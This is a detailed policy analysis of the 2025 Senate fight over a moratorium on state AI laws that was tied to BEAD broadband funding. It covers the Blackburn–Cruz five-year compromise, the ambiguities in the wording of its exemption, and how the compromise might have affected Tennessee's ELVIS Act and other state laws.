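# The Blackburn–Cruz compromise on a five-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its collapse

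## The proposed ban on state AI laws and Blackburn's objection to it

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws into their main tax-and-spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposal more than once, first to satisfy the chamber's budget rules and then to win votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican on his committee, was one of the senators whose support he lacked. On 29 June the two agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for certain state laws. The agreement lasted about a day, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to delete the whole provision, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

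Preemption is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium included no national rule, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter report on the lobbying behind the moratorium, found almost no precedent for that. Most of the argument that followed, including Blackburn's part in it, was about the lack of a national rule.

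### From a flat ban to a condition on money

Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, reported that the clause startled observers of the tech industry and outraged state governments. It would have barred states, counties and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last category extended well beyond chatbots and image generators to any process of machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a human decision.

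The exceptions were narrow, as the full text in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) shows. States could still enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty, an exception the House added shortly before passage, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. They could also enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to ease AI adoption, but any requirement in such a law had to come from federal law or from a generally applicable law, meaning one that does not single out AI. The drafters joined these tests with "and", so on a literal reading an ordinary consumer-protection statute would have failed the first test because it does nothing to ease AI adoption.

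The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The Senate was harder because Republicans had chosen to use budget reconciliation. This procedure lets a bill pass by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision that does not affect the budget, or that affects it only incidentally to another policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions comply, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A bare prohibition on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money, so the rule would probably have excluded it.

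Cruz's answer, released on 5 June, attached the moratorium to federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend high-speed internet. Cruz's text, which appears in full in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and allowed spending on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. Subsection (p) barred the federal government from committing BEAD money to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. A separate clause allowed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of BEAD, to "deobligate", or take back, grants already awarded to such a state. Cruz also left out the House's exception for criminal penalties.

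How much money a state stood to lose was in dispute from the first day. Roll Call (2025) said the condition applied to the new $500 million. On the same day, Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) said NTIA could now also claw back the $42.45 billion the government had already committed to the states. The $500 million was in the text from 5 June, and Cruz narrowed the reach of the penalty over the next three weeks. Later accounts sometimes wrongly describe this as a change from a condition on the larger fund to a condition on a small new one.

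MacDonough cleared the provision on Saturday 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). By then, the drafters had replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025). Four days later, Cruz published another revision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described it as an "optional $500 million state AI program" that did not affect technology-neutral state laws.

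Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that the $500 million, 1.2 per cent of the programme, could still be used as leverage over all of it. NTIA had committed $317 million to Utah, for example, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. She read subsection (p) as freezing that money until Utah certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws, including one that requires businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. If Utah refused, NTIA could take the money back and give it to states that had certified.

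The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought she was wrong about subsection (p), which it read as applying only to the new money and later appropriations. It agreed with her about the claw-back, which it found "clearly and unambiguously" applied to the full $42.45 billion. This seriously undermines Cruz's description of the programme as optional, and later events support the critics. MacDonough reopened her ruling on Thursday 26 June, and according to Obsolete, the rewrite that followed closed this route to the full sum. She cleared the new version on 27 June (Bublé, 2025, *Senate Says AI Is In, Some Spectrum Parts Out Of Budget Bill*). Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "the issue is settled."

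Obsolete read the new text to mean that a state could keep both its AI laws and its broadband grant if it declined the $500 million, but would put its entire BEAD share at risk if it accepted any of the new money and kept enforcing AI laws. The offer was therefore most tempting to states where broadband money mattered most. Montana and New York were due similar BEAD totals, but Montana's equalled 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 per cent. Rural Republican states were the most likely to give up enforcing their AI laws in exchange for the money, and some of their senators had recognised this.

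### The votes

Cruz argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. A committee one-pager quoted by Government Technology said that a single state "should not have the power to set AI rules for the ...". The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed. The case was weakest on evidence that state laws actually conflicted. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters for two laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank in favour of the pause, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions do make more work for a small company's lawyers, but they are a smaller problem than contradictory duties would be.

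The parliamentarian's approval meant only that the provision could stay in the bill if senators wanted it there. Before the final vote on a reconciliation bill, the Senate holds a vote-a-rama, a long run of votes on amendments, and an amendment to delete the pause needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. If every Democrat and three Republicans voted to delete the pause, the vote would be tied 50–50, and the amendment would fail unless the vice-president voted for it. If a fourth Republican joined them, the amendment would pass 51–49.

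Cruz appeared to have lost four Republican senators. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent opponents. Hawley was the most committed of them. On 24 June he promised on Steve Bannon's podcast that opponents would strip the provision out on the Senate floor if it stayed in the bill, and the law firm Mintz reported that he planned to offer the amendment himself. Paul told the Tribune two days later that he would support such an amendment if somebody offered one. Johnson had publicly declared his opposition, as Inside Global Tech (2025) noted, but Axios did not list him among those who signed a letter against the provision that week.

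Besides these four, other Republicans had doubts but had not said how they would vote. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had voiced concerns. John Cornyn of Texas worried about what would happen to his state's new AI law, but he was also unsure that Congress could write a federal one that kept up with the technology. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina told Privacy Daily (2025) that he saw the need for uniform rules, but that Blackburn had suggested the wording might deny copyright protections, and he was waiting to see whether she and Cruz could "find a resolution". Blackburn's agreement could therefore help Cruz win other votes besides her own.

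Even if the moratorium had survived the Senate, it would still have faced difficulty in the House. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill when the House passed it by one vote, said she would oppose it if it came back with the moratorium in it. The moratorium's opponents worried that if the Senate voted to remove it, Majority Leader John Thune would restore it in a late package amendment that Republicans would pass on party lines.

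### Blackburn's objection

Blackburn entered the dispute as an ally of the music industry. In May she had chaired a hearing on AI deepfakes at which the country singer Martina McBride asked Congress to protect people nationally against digital copies of themselves (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Tennessee Artist Martina McBride Urges Congress to Pass Blackburn’s NO FAKES Act*, 2025). Blackburn's bill to provide that protection, the NO FAKES Act, had not passed, but Tennessee had adopted the ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against the unauthorised imitation of a person's voice or likeness.

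On 18 June Blackburn appeared with Cantwell and their states' attorneys general to oppose the moratorium. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), she began with the musicians, songwriters and authors for whom name, image, likeness and voice are their "stock and trade". She said the moratorium would stop Tennessee from carrying out the law that protected them, and that in ten years somebody could build "an entire virtual you" of an artist. She wanted Congress to advance federal measures including the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), another of her bills, and argued that the states were filling the gap until such laws passed. She also thought a reconciliation bill was the wrong place for such a policy.

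Blackburn accepted federal preemption in principle. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, published after the vote, she described KOSA as "federally preemptive legislation" and defended the states' right to act until Congress passed it. She had also strongly advocated the larger bill that contained the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). These positions made it possible for a sponsor to negotiate with her.

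Cruz denied that there was anything to negotiate, telling Privacy Daily that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act". His opponents were not certain that it did. *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, a Senate Commerce Committee release on the 18 June event, listed laws against AI copies of performers as ones the provision would "possibly preempt". At the event, Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, explained why even uncertainty was a problem. He said that some traditional laws clearly covered harm done with AI, and that in those cases a state "would have an argument under the exception". But he said AI products were becoming so sophisticated that existing laws might not keep up, and large companies would argue in any case that the moratorium barred enforcement wherever a product had an AI component.

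Skrmetti had already helped to organise opposition among his counterparts. Blackburn's article puts the number of state attorneys general against the moratorium at 37, while Inside Privacy and the release on the 18 June event put it at 40. Both figures come from one letter. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists four leaders and 36 other signatories. Of these 40, 37 represent states and three represent the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. The attorneys general had written the letter by 16 May, before the House voted and three weeks before Cruz introduced the broadband money, so they were opposing the flat ban.

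On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Thune and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to remove the Senate's moratorium provision from the bill. The Republican governors (2025) praised the bill as a whole but objected to "one small portion of it" that they said threatened the states' work against the misuse of AI. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the governors of Tennessee, Hawley's Missouri, Graham's South Carolina and Thune's South Dakota among the signatories. The governor of Texas did not sign.

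In the last week of June, Blackburn was both pressing for the provision's removal and negotiating over its terms. On 25 June she sent Thune a letter, co-signed by Hawley and Paul, asking him to remove it. She had also privately proposed terms to Cruz, which Axios (2025) saw and published on 26 June. These would have shortened the pause from ten years to two and exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, civil torts (the law under which people sue for injuries), and children's online safety. Her spokesperson said that she did not plan to offer these terms as an amendment and still opposed the provision.

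The talks seemed to have failed by Friday 27 June. Blackburn's office announced that she would move to delete the provision herself after "repeated attempts" to find a solution with Cruz "to no avail", according to Axios' *Blackburn to offer amendment to strip AI pause from budget bill*. Advocates on both sides expected the vote on deletion overnight on Sunday 29 June. Cruz had the weekend to win back one Republican, and only Blackburn had told him what she wanted in return for her support.

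## What the compromise changed in the text

Blackburn announced her deal with Cruz on Sunday 29 June, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives the same date for the amendment's submission to the Senate. The amendment would have replaced section 40012 of the bill, which contained both the pause and the $500 million, with a new version. That version halved the length of the pause. Its rewritten exemption for state laws named the subjects Blackburn cared about but also added a condition.

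### Five years instead of ten

Under the official text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a state that took any of the new money could not enforce its AI laws for five years from the date the bill became law, regardless of when it took the money. The bill became law, without the pause, on 4 July 2025, so a five-year pause would have ended in July 2030. The $500 million would have remained available until 30 September 2030. In theory, a state could have waited for the pause to end and then taken money, though nothing required NTIA to keep any until then.

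Blackburn had privately proposed two years, and five was nearer to her figure than to Cruz's ten.

### The exemption and its condition

Cruz's draft of 5 June, which the Transparency Coalition published in full, let a state impose requirements on AI if they came from federal law or from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Common law consists of rules judges have built up case by case, including those on negligence and fraud. The draft set no further test for common law to meet. Cruz revised the text twice before the deal, but this exemption seems to have survived. The Center for American Progress (2025) describes the later version of the ten-year pause as still exempting generally applicable state law, "such as common law".

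Amendment 2602 kept the category of generally applicable law and added to it. The examples now included laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (which let people control the commercial use of their identity), and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as common law. The amendment described these as laws that "may address" AI, provided they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden" and to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the law in question.

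Some of these changes helped the states. A law that mentions AI by name is hard to call generally applicable, but the words "may address" let a state argue that such a law could still qualify. The amendment also protected "any necessary documentation for enforcement" of likeness rights, probably because the same clause elsewhere barred states from placing documentation requirements on AI. The reference to child sexual abuse material mattered because Cruz had dropped the House's exception for laws with criminal penalties, and the compromise did not restore it.

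The burden condition, by contrast, narrowed the exemption for generally applicable laws. Arnold and Bullock (2025) identified it as a new requirement in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI published within hours of the deal. Under earlier drafts, a law was exempt if it was generally applicable, but the compromise also required that it not burden AI too much. They warned that some laws exempt under those drafts, such as those on data protection or facial recognition, might no longer qualify.

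Common law lost its unconditional protection in the same way, which was easy to miss because the words "a body of common law" remained in the text. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version" on this point, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Under the 5 June wording, if the exemption worked as Cruz described it, a company facing a negligence claim over an AI product could not have used the pause to challenge negligence law itself. The compromise would have let the company argue that applying negligence law to its product was an undue burden.

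It is unclear how often that argument would have succeeded. Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that law as general as common law would burden AI disproportionately. But the drafters wrote "undue or disproportionate", so a company that could not show that it was burdened more than other businesses could still have claimed that the burden was excessive in itself. The AFL-CIO was right about the wording, though it may have overestimated the practical effect.

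A reader could dispute whether the condition applied to the whole list or only to the last item, common law. The answer depends partly on punctuation, which differs between the published versions. The Congressional Record and the draft on Blackburn's website, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, have a comma between "common law" and "that may address", and a pair of commas around the burden condition. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, omits these commas.

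With the commas in place, the examples read as an aside, and "that may address" refers back to "generally applicable law or regulation". The condition then covers every law in the category, including those on children's safety and likeness. Arnold and Bullock reached the same result, relying on the comma and on the point that common law least needed such a limit. Without the comma, the condition is easier to attach to common law alone. Cantwell still argued in her release that the condition would endanger child-safety laws, so her misquotation slightly weakened her own case. Common law is subject to the condition on either reading.

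The amendment did not define "undue" or "disproportionate" or assign an agency to interpret them, so judges would probably have had to. In an earlier commentary, also called *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) had noted that the pause prohibited state enforcement directly, without requiring any action by the Commerce Department. They added that courts had allowed private parties to sue under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act, citing the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*. On that view, a company could have gone to court as soon as a participating state tried to enforce a law against it. Cantwell said that states and parents would have to prove the burden was acceptable, but the amendment did not settle who had to prove what.

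### Licences and fees

The remaining changes to the exemptions were small. Cruz's earlier text had protected laws that streamlined licensing, permitting, zoning and similar procedures "in a manner that facilitates the adoption" of AI. The compromise required only that the procedures be "related to the adoption or deployment" of AI, so a state would no longer have to show that streamlining them helped AI spread. Arnold and Bullock considered the new wording slightly broader but of little importance.

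The amendment kept the substance of the fee rule. Any fee or bond still had to be reasonable and based on cost, and had to treat AI systems like other systems that perform comparable functions. A state could have charged a fee to cover the cost of processing a permit, for example, but not to discourage AI. The amendment grouped the other two tests into one subparagraph and left the fee rule in its own. Arnold and Bullock thought this slight change was probably meant to clarify that the rule applied both to laws that eased AI adoption and to generally applicable laws.

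The 5 June draft joined its tests with "and", as the House bill did. Amendment 2602 put "or" between the two main tests, so an ordinary consumer-protection law no longer had to ease AI adoption as well. This change probably came from Cruz's own revisions rather than the compromise. Arnold and Bullock described the compromise's restructuring as slight and connected it with the fee rule, which they would hardly have done if it had included a change this large.

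### The broadband money

The compromise kept the definitions of AI and automated decision systems from June's first draft, along with the basic ban on "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" them. It also kept the $500 million, including $25 million for what the bill called master services agreements. These were bulk contracts that NTIA would negotiate so that companies building with grant money could buy AI infrastructure at a discount. Digital Policy Alert lists both sums in Cruz's text of 25 June. A state that accepted the money had to certify that its grant recipients were using the contracts or had found terms at least as good.

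As in Cruz's last draft, a state that took any of the new money and then broke either the pause or this purchasing rule could lose its whole BEAD grant. Cruz's office accepted this but disagreed with Cantwell about whether a state could safely refuse the new money.

Cantwell's argument against the compromise differed from the one in her earlier memo, which Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) dates to 26 June. She said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could distribute the $500 million to all states under BEAD's existing formula instead of inviting them to apply for it. Every state needed his approval for its broadband plan, and he could withhold it until the state added the new money to the plan and accepted the pause that came with it. She thought the danger was greatest for money that Commerce had not yet allocated or had taken back.

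Cruz's office replied that participation was voluntary, that the amendment did not change this, and that Cantwell was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The wording mostly supports Cruz. The certifications and penalties tied to the pause applied only to states that had received some of the new appropriation, and the amendment did not make a state's older grant depend on accepting the new money. Bullock and Arnold had found another risk in an earlier draft, which was that Commerce might take back a state's old money for poor performance and then attach the pause when it granted the money again. Amendment 2602 appears to remove that risk because it attached the pause only to the $500 million.

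Cantwell's concern about pressure was still reasonable. The amendment described no application process and no procedure for declining the money. Broadband Breakfast reported that the government had committed all the BEAD funds to states and territories, which could not spend them on construction without federal approval. Commerce had changed the programme's rules that month, and final plans were due on 4 September. A governor refusing the new money would have had to do so while waiting for a decision from Lutnick, who supported the moratorium.

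### What each senator gained

Blackburn presented the deal as protection for people whom Congress had failed. In the statement The Hill carried, she said Congress had "proven incapable of passing legislation to govern the virtual space" and that she was still fighting for federal protections. She had said something similar on 18 June, when she opposed the moratorium and cited Congress's failure as a reason to leave the states alone. Now she cited that failure to explain why certain state laws needed an exemption.

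Blackburn's private terms from the previous week are a better measure of what she won. They would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil torts and children's online safety. She got a shorter pause and a mention of nearly every subject on her list. But the deal had no exemption for existing laws, so the ELVIS Act would have had to qualify as generally applicable and then pass the burden test. The deal also gave civil torts, which are mostly common law, less protection than Cruz's own draft had.

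Cruz gave up five years of the moratorium and kept the rest of its structure. By his own account, he conceded little by listing exempt subjects, because his office had already told Axios that laws not specific to technology, such as those on consumer protection or intellectual property, would be unaffected. In return he gained Blackburn as a co-sponsor and a new condition that companies could use against state laws. As he withdrew the agreement on the Senate floor, he said that it protected children and creative artists and that President Trump had called it "terrific". He also said it would have passed easily, which was optimistic because Hawley, Paul and Johnson had all opposed the pause and, with every Democrat, could have forced a tie on deleting it.

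### Other ways to write it

The senators could have protected laws on the named subjects much more firmly by ending the exemption after the words "common law" and dropping the condition. Cruz had reason to resist this because a legislature might have regulated AI as it liked by calling its law a child-safety or consumer-protection law. Blackburn's earlier proposal to exempt laws already in force would have limited that risk. Companies could have identified those laws in advance, and no judge would have had to weigh burdens, but states could not have responded to new harms until the pause ended.

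Blackburn had also proposed a two-year pause, which would have kept the ambiguities but shortened the time in which they could do damage. Two Democrats focused on funding instead. According to Communications Daily (2025), Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted BEAD to connect every home, business, library and school before any of its funding went to AI infrastructure. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware proposed removing any language in the bill that would undermine access to affordable internet service.

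Deleting the provision was the simplest choice, since it left no exemption to interpret. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to delete it on 30 June. Blackburn had announced her own deletion amendment two days before she made the deal with Cruz.

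## Whether the exemption would have protected the laws it named

Suppose Tennessee had taken some of the new money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company selling copies of singers' voices. A judge would first have decided whether the Act limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI or automated decision systems. If it did not, the pause would not have covered it, and Tennessee would have needed no exemption. If it did, Tennessee could have enforced the Act only if it was generally applicable, put no undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and reasonably served a purpose broader than regulating AI.

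A state could have avoided all of this by refusing the money. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), including the children's media group Common Sense Media, told Senate leaders on 30 June that many states with AI laws would probably refuse, because $500 million was not much to divide among the states. Those states would have kept enforcing the differing rules that Cruz wanted to end. Tennessee might have refused, since its governor had signed the letter against the pause.

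### Whether the condition covered the named laws

Arnold and Bullock read the burden condition as covering every law on the list, and they argued that the ELVIS Act's effects fell almost entirely on AI companies. They therefore concluded that the Act would probably not have qualified for the exemption. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, was more tentative and said the compromise "arguably" still blocked such laws.

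The grammatical argument for this reading is good but not conclusive. Arnold and Bullock conceded that qualifying phrases at the end of a list "always vex courts". The comma after "common law" supports their reading, and so does the repetition in the clause. The clause opens with "a generally applicable law or regulation" and closes with the purposes "of the law or regulation", and the second phrase most naturally refers back to the first.

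But the senators presumably named these subjects to protect them, and a condition that excluded most laws on them would have made the list nearly pointless. Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exclude laws that protect children and creators. Gross (2025) reported in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* that Tennessee could keep enforcing the ELVIS Act. A judge might have reached the same result by treating the list as Congress's examples of acceptable laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an explainer on the earlier ten-year version, noted that courts sometimes presume Congress did not mean to override state law, and might therefore read ambiguous wording narrowly.

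Arnold and Bullock probably have the better reading of the grammar. But a condition that covers likeness laws in general would not necessarily defeat all of them, and a judge could have treated parts of the ELVIS Act differently.

### The ELVIS Act

The Act amended a 1984 Tennessee statute that gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. They could sue anyone who used these without consent in advertising, sales or fundraising. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a marked-up copy of the statute, shows that the legislature added "voice" to these protections. It defined a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated.

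The legislature also created two new grounds for a lawsuit. Under one of them, in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public is liable if they know the person did not authorise it. The method makes no difference, so a human mimic who released a convincing imitation of a singer could be as liable as someone who made one with AI. News, parody and some other uses are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

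The other new ground applies to anyone who distributes "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" made mainly to imitate a person. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought the general ban could cover any unauthorised use of a voice, but called the tool provision "squarely targeted" at those responsible for AI that generates audio. The enacted law adds two limits that are missing from the wording the firm quoted. The tool's primary purpose or function must be to produce the voice or image of "a particular, identifiable individual", and the distributor must know that the individual did not authorise it. The provision would probably not cover a general text-to-speech program, but it would cover a program sold as a copy of one named singer.

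Tennessee could have argued that the general ban did not regulate AI, because it governs what people publish and not the software they use. A company could have replied that "otherwise regulating" was broad enough to include the ban, particularly if its service published the cloned voice automatically. The tool provision restricts the distribution of algorithms and software, so the pause would have covered it wherever the tool used AI.

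Neither provision mentions artificial intelligence, which helps Tennessee's case that the Act is generally applicable. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists the Act among laws that "specifically call out AI", a description that fits the Illinois and Utah laws on the list but not Tennessee's. The coalition relied instead on the reason for the Act, saying Tennessee wrote it in direct response to AI imitation.

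Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, later used the ELVIS Act to illustrate how hard it was to predict how courts would interpret “generally applicable”. The Act covers any technological means of reproducing a voice, but the legislature obviously passed it because of advances in AI. It is unclear which of these facts a court would have found more important. Bullock knew of no case that shed much light on the problem and expected different courts to reach different conclusions.

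The amendment did not specify what a judge should compare when applying the burden test. If a judge compared the duties the Act places on different people, the Act would treat AI no worse than anything else, since a human mimic and a voice-cloning company need the same permission. Arnold and Bullock compared who would bear the burden in practice. That comparison goes against Tennessee, especially on the tool provision, because few products other than AI exist mainly to reproduce a particular person's voice. "Disproportionate" could also mean out of proportion to the harm a law prevents. Tennessee could then have answered that the new provisions affect only people who knowingly use someone's identity without permission or knowingly supply the means.

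Tennessee would have had less trouble with the requirement to "reasonably effectuate" a broader purpose. The state had protected names and likenesses for forty years, and a rule against cloned voices serves the same purpose. It would have been harder to show that a new law solely about AI voice clones had a purpose beyond AI.

The general ban therefore had a reasonable chance of surviving, while the tool provision would have been hard to defend. Arnold and Bullock judged the Act as a whole, but a court might have treated the two provisions separately. Cantwell similarly expected the pause to block the AI provisions of state privacy laws and leave the rest in force. Losing the tool provision would still have been an important loss for musicians, because it lets them sue the supplier of a cloning program instead of each person who uses it.

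The Act also makes unauthorised use a misdemeanour. If Cruz had kept the House's exception for criminal penalties, it could have preserved at least that part of the Act.

### Thierer's reply

Adam Thierer, a supporter of the pause, thought the critics had misread the deal. His paper for the free-market R Street Institute, *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, argued that the new language "clarifies what was already true". The moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws, including those on civil rights and product recalls, and the amendment only added a few more examples. Thierer expected instead that states would "contort" the exemption to regulate AI under other names.

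Thierer's description fits the list of subjects better than the burden condition. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a law firm's account, described a proposal to "significantly rewrite" the exception. Courts normally assume that Congress adds words to a law for a reason, and a condition that excluded nothing would have had no effect. Thierer denied that the condition would undercut the exemption but did not explain what else it would do.

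The danger of evasion may best explain the condition. The ELVIS Act is close to what Thierer worried about, since the legislature passed it because of AI but left AI out of the wording. A burden test would have let judges consider such a law's effects, so that a state could not escape the pause just by avoiding the words "artificial intelligence". But the test could do this only by withdrawing protection from some laws that would otherwise have counted as generally applicable. If it worked this way, the ELVIS Act was among the laws most at risk of losing protection.

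### Other state laws

A law on how social media companies recommend content to children would have been more exposed to the moratorium than the ELVIS Act. The software that chooses what appears in a social media feed makes recommendations, so it could count as an automated decision system. Cantwell argued in her Senate Commerce Committee release on the compromise that laws on harmful algorithms "necessarily will regulate" these systems. Although the amendment named child online safety as an example of generally applicable law, a rule about recommendation algorithms burdens automated systems and not human editors, so it would probably have failed a test based on effects. The coalition said that many recent laws burden AI "by design" because legislatures wrote them to address problems that algorithms and AI had created.

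Laws that require websites to check users' ages had a better chance of surviving. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) argued that the House version would block these too, because software that checks ages or flags harmful content is an automated decision system. But a law that tells a site to keep children out regulates the site, which may be able to comply without such software. Techdirt's argument is stronger for laws that set standards for the software itself.

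For child sexual abuse material, much would have depended on whether a law targeted images or software. A ban on possessing such images, however they were made, hardly regulates AI, while a ban on AI programs built to make them does so directly. Few judges would call the burden of banning those programs undue, but the condition also included the word "disproportionate", and a defendant could have argued that a rule aimed only at AI was disproportionate however good the reason for it. That argument would probably have failed, and under the House's exception for criminal penalties, a defendant facing a criminal charge could not have made it.

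The pause might have stopped Arkansas from applying its robocall law to newer dialling systems but not to older ones. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialling with recorded messages since 1981, and Louisiana since 1991. Cantwell argued that the pause would block such laws because they treat telemarketers who use dialling machines differently from those who use people, and so are not generally applicable. The laws do treat them differently, but a machine that works through a list of numbers analyses no data, so it probably does not meet the bill's definition of an automated decision system. A modern system that analyses customer data to choose whom to call would meet the definition more easily.

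Ordinary consumer protection law was much safer from the moratorium. A statute against deceptive practices forbids a company from lying about its product, whether the product is a chatbot or a car. R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that such laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

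Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) overstated the condition's reach in saying that it effectively undermined every state consumer protection law. The condition limited an exemption from the moratorium, so it mattered only where a law regulated AI. A company would also have had to persuade a judge that a duty not to deceive customers, which applies to every other business, was too great a burden on AI.

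In the AFL-CIO's letter on the threat to common law, Calemine (2025) mentioned negligence, fraud and invasion of privacy. Negligence law was probably at greater risk than fraud law, because a court has to decide how much care a developer should have taken, and a company could have disputed that standard. It is much harder to argue that an AI company should be exempt from fraud law.

General privacy statutes would have been less protected than other consumer laws. Cantwell listed 17 states, including Tennessee and Texas, that let consumers opt out of profiling, which usually means using automated systems to predict things such as a person's health or finances from their personal data. Most of each statute would probably have survived, but the right to opt out would have been more vulnerable because it applies to automated systems by definition.

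### Who could sue and who would have to prove what

Companies could probably have tested these questions themselves. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) describes how. A company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal court for a declaratory judgment, which is a ruling on the parties' legal rights. A company that had already been sued could have raised the pause as a defence, in state court if it was based in that state or in federal court if it was based elsewhere.

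Arnold and Bullock also saw this right to sue as a possible breach of the Byrd Rule. Under the rule, the moratorium had to be a necessary term or condition of federal spending, and they argued that lawsuits by companies outside the grant agreement could not be one. They suggested enforcing the moratorium only by withdrawing or denying the new BEAD money, which would have ruled out private lawsuits. The latest text on the afternoon of 30 June still did not include this limit.

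Companies could have tried the same defence in cases already under way. Cantwell pointed to a lawsuit in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. She also cited a case against TikTok over algorithms that allegedly kept showing a girl videos promoting anorexia. Such claims often rely on consumer protection or negligence law, where the exemption was strongest, so the defence would probably have delayed more of them than it ended.

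The ELVIS Act poses a further difficulty because artists and record companies can sue under it themselves. Under the pause, states and local governments could not "enforce" their AI laws, so a singer could have argued that a private lawsuit was not enforcement by the state. But the 5 June draft that the Transparency Coalition published listed civil liability among the requirements that a state could impose on AI only through federal or generally applicable law. This suggests that the drafters meant the pause to cover private claims, and Cantwell's summary assumed that they did.

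The amendment did not specify who would have to prove whether a state law placed an undue burden on AI, so Cantwell and the coalition went too far in saying that the states would. Ordinary legal practice supports either reading. A defendant who argues that federal law overrides a state law generally has to prove it, which would have helped the states. But a party that relies on an exception often has to show that it qualifies, which would have helped the companies.

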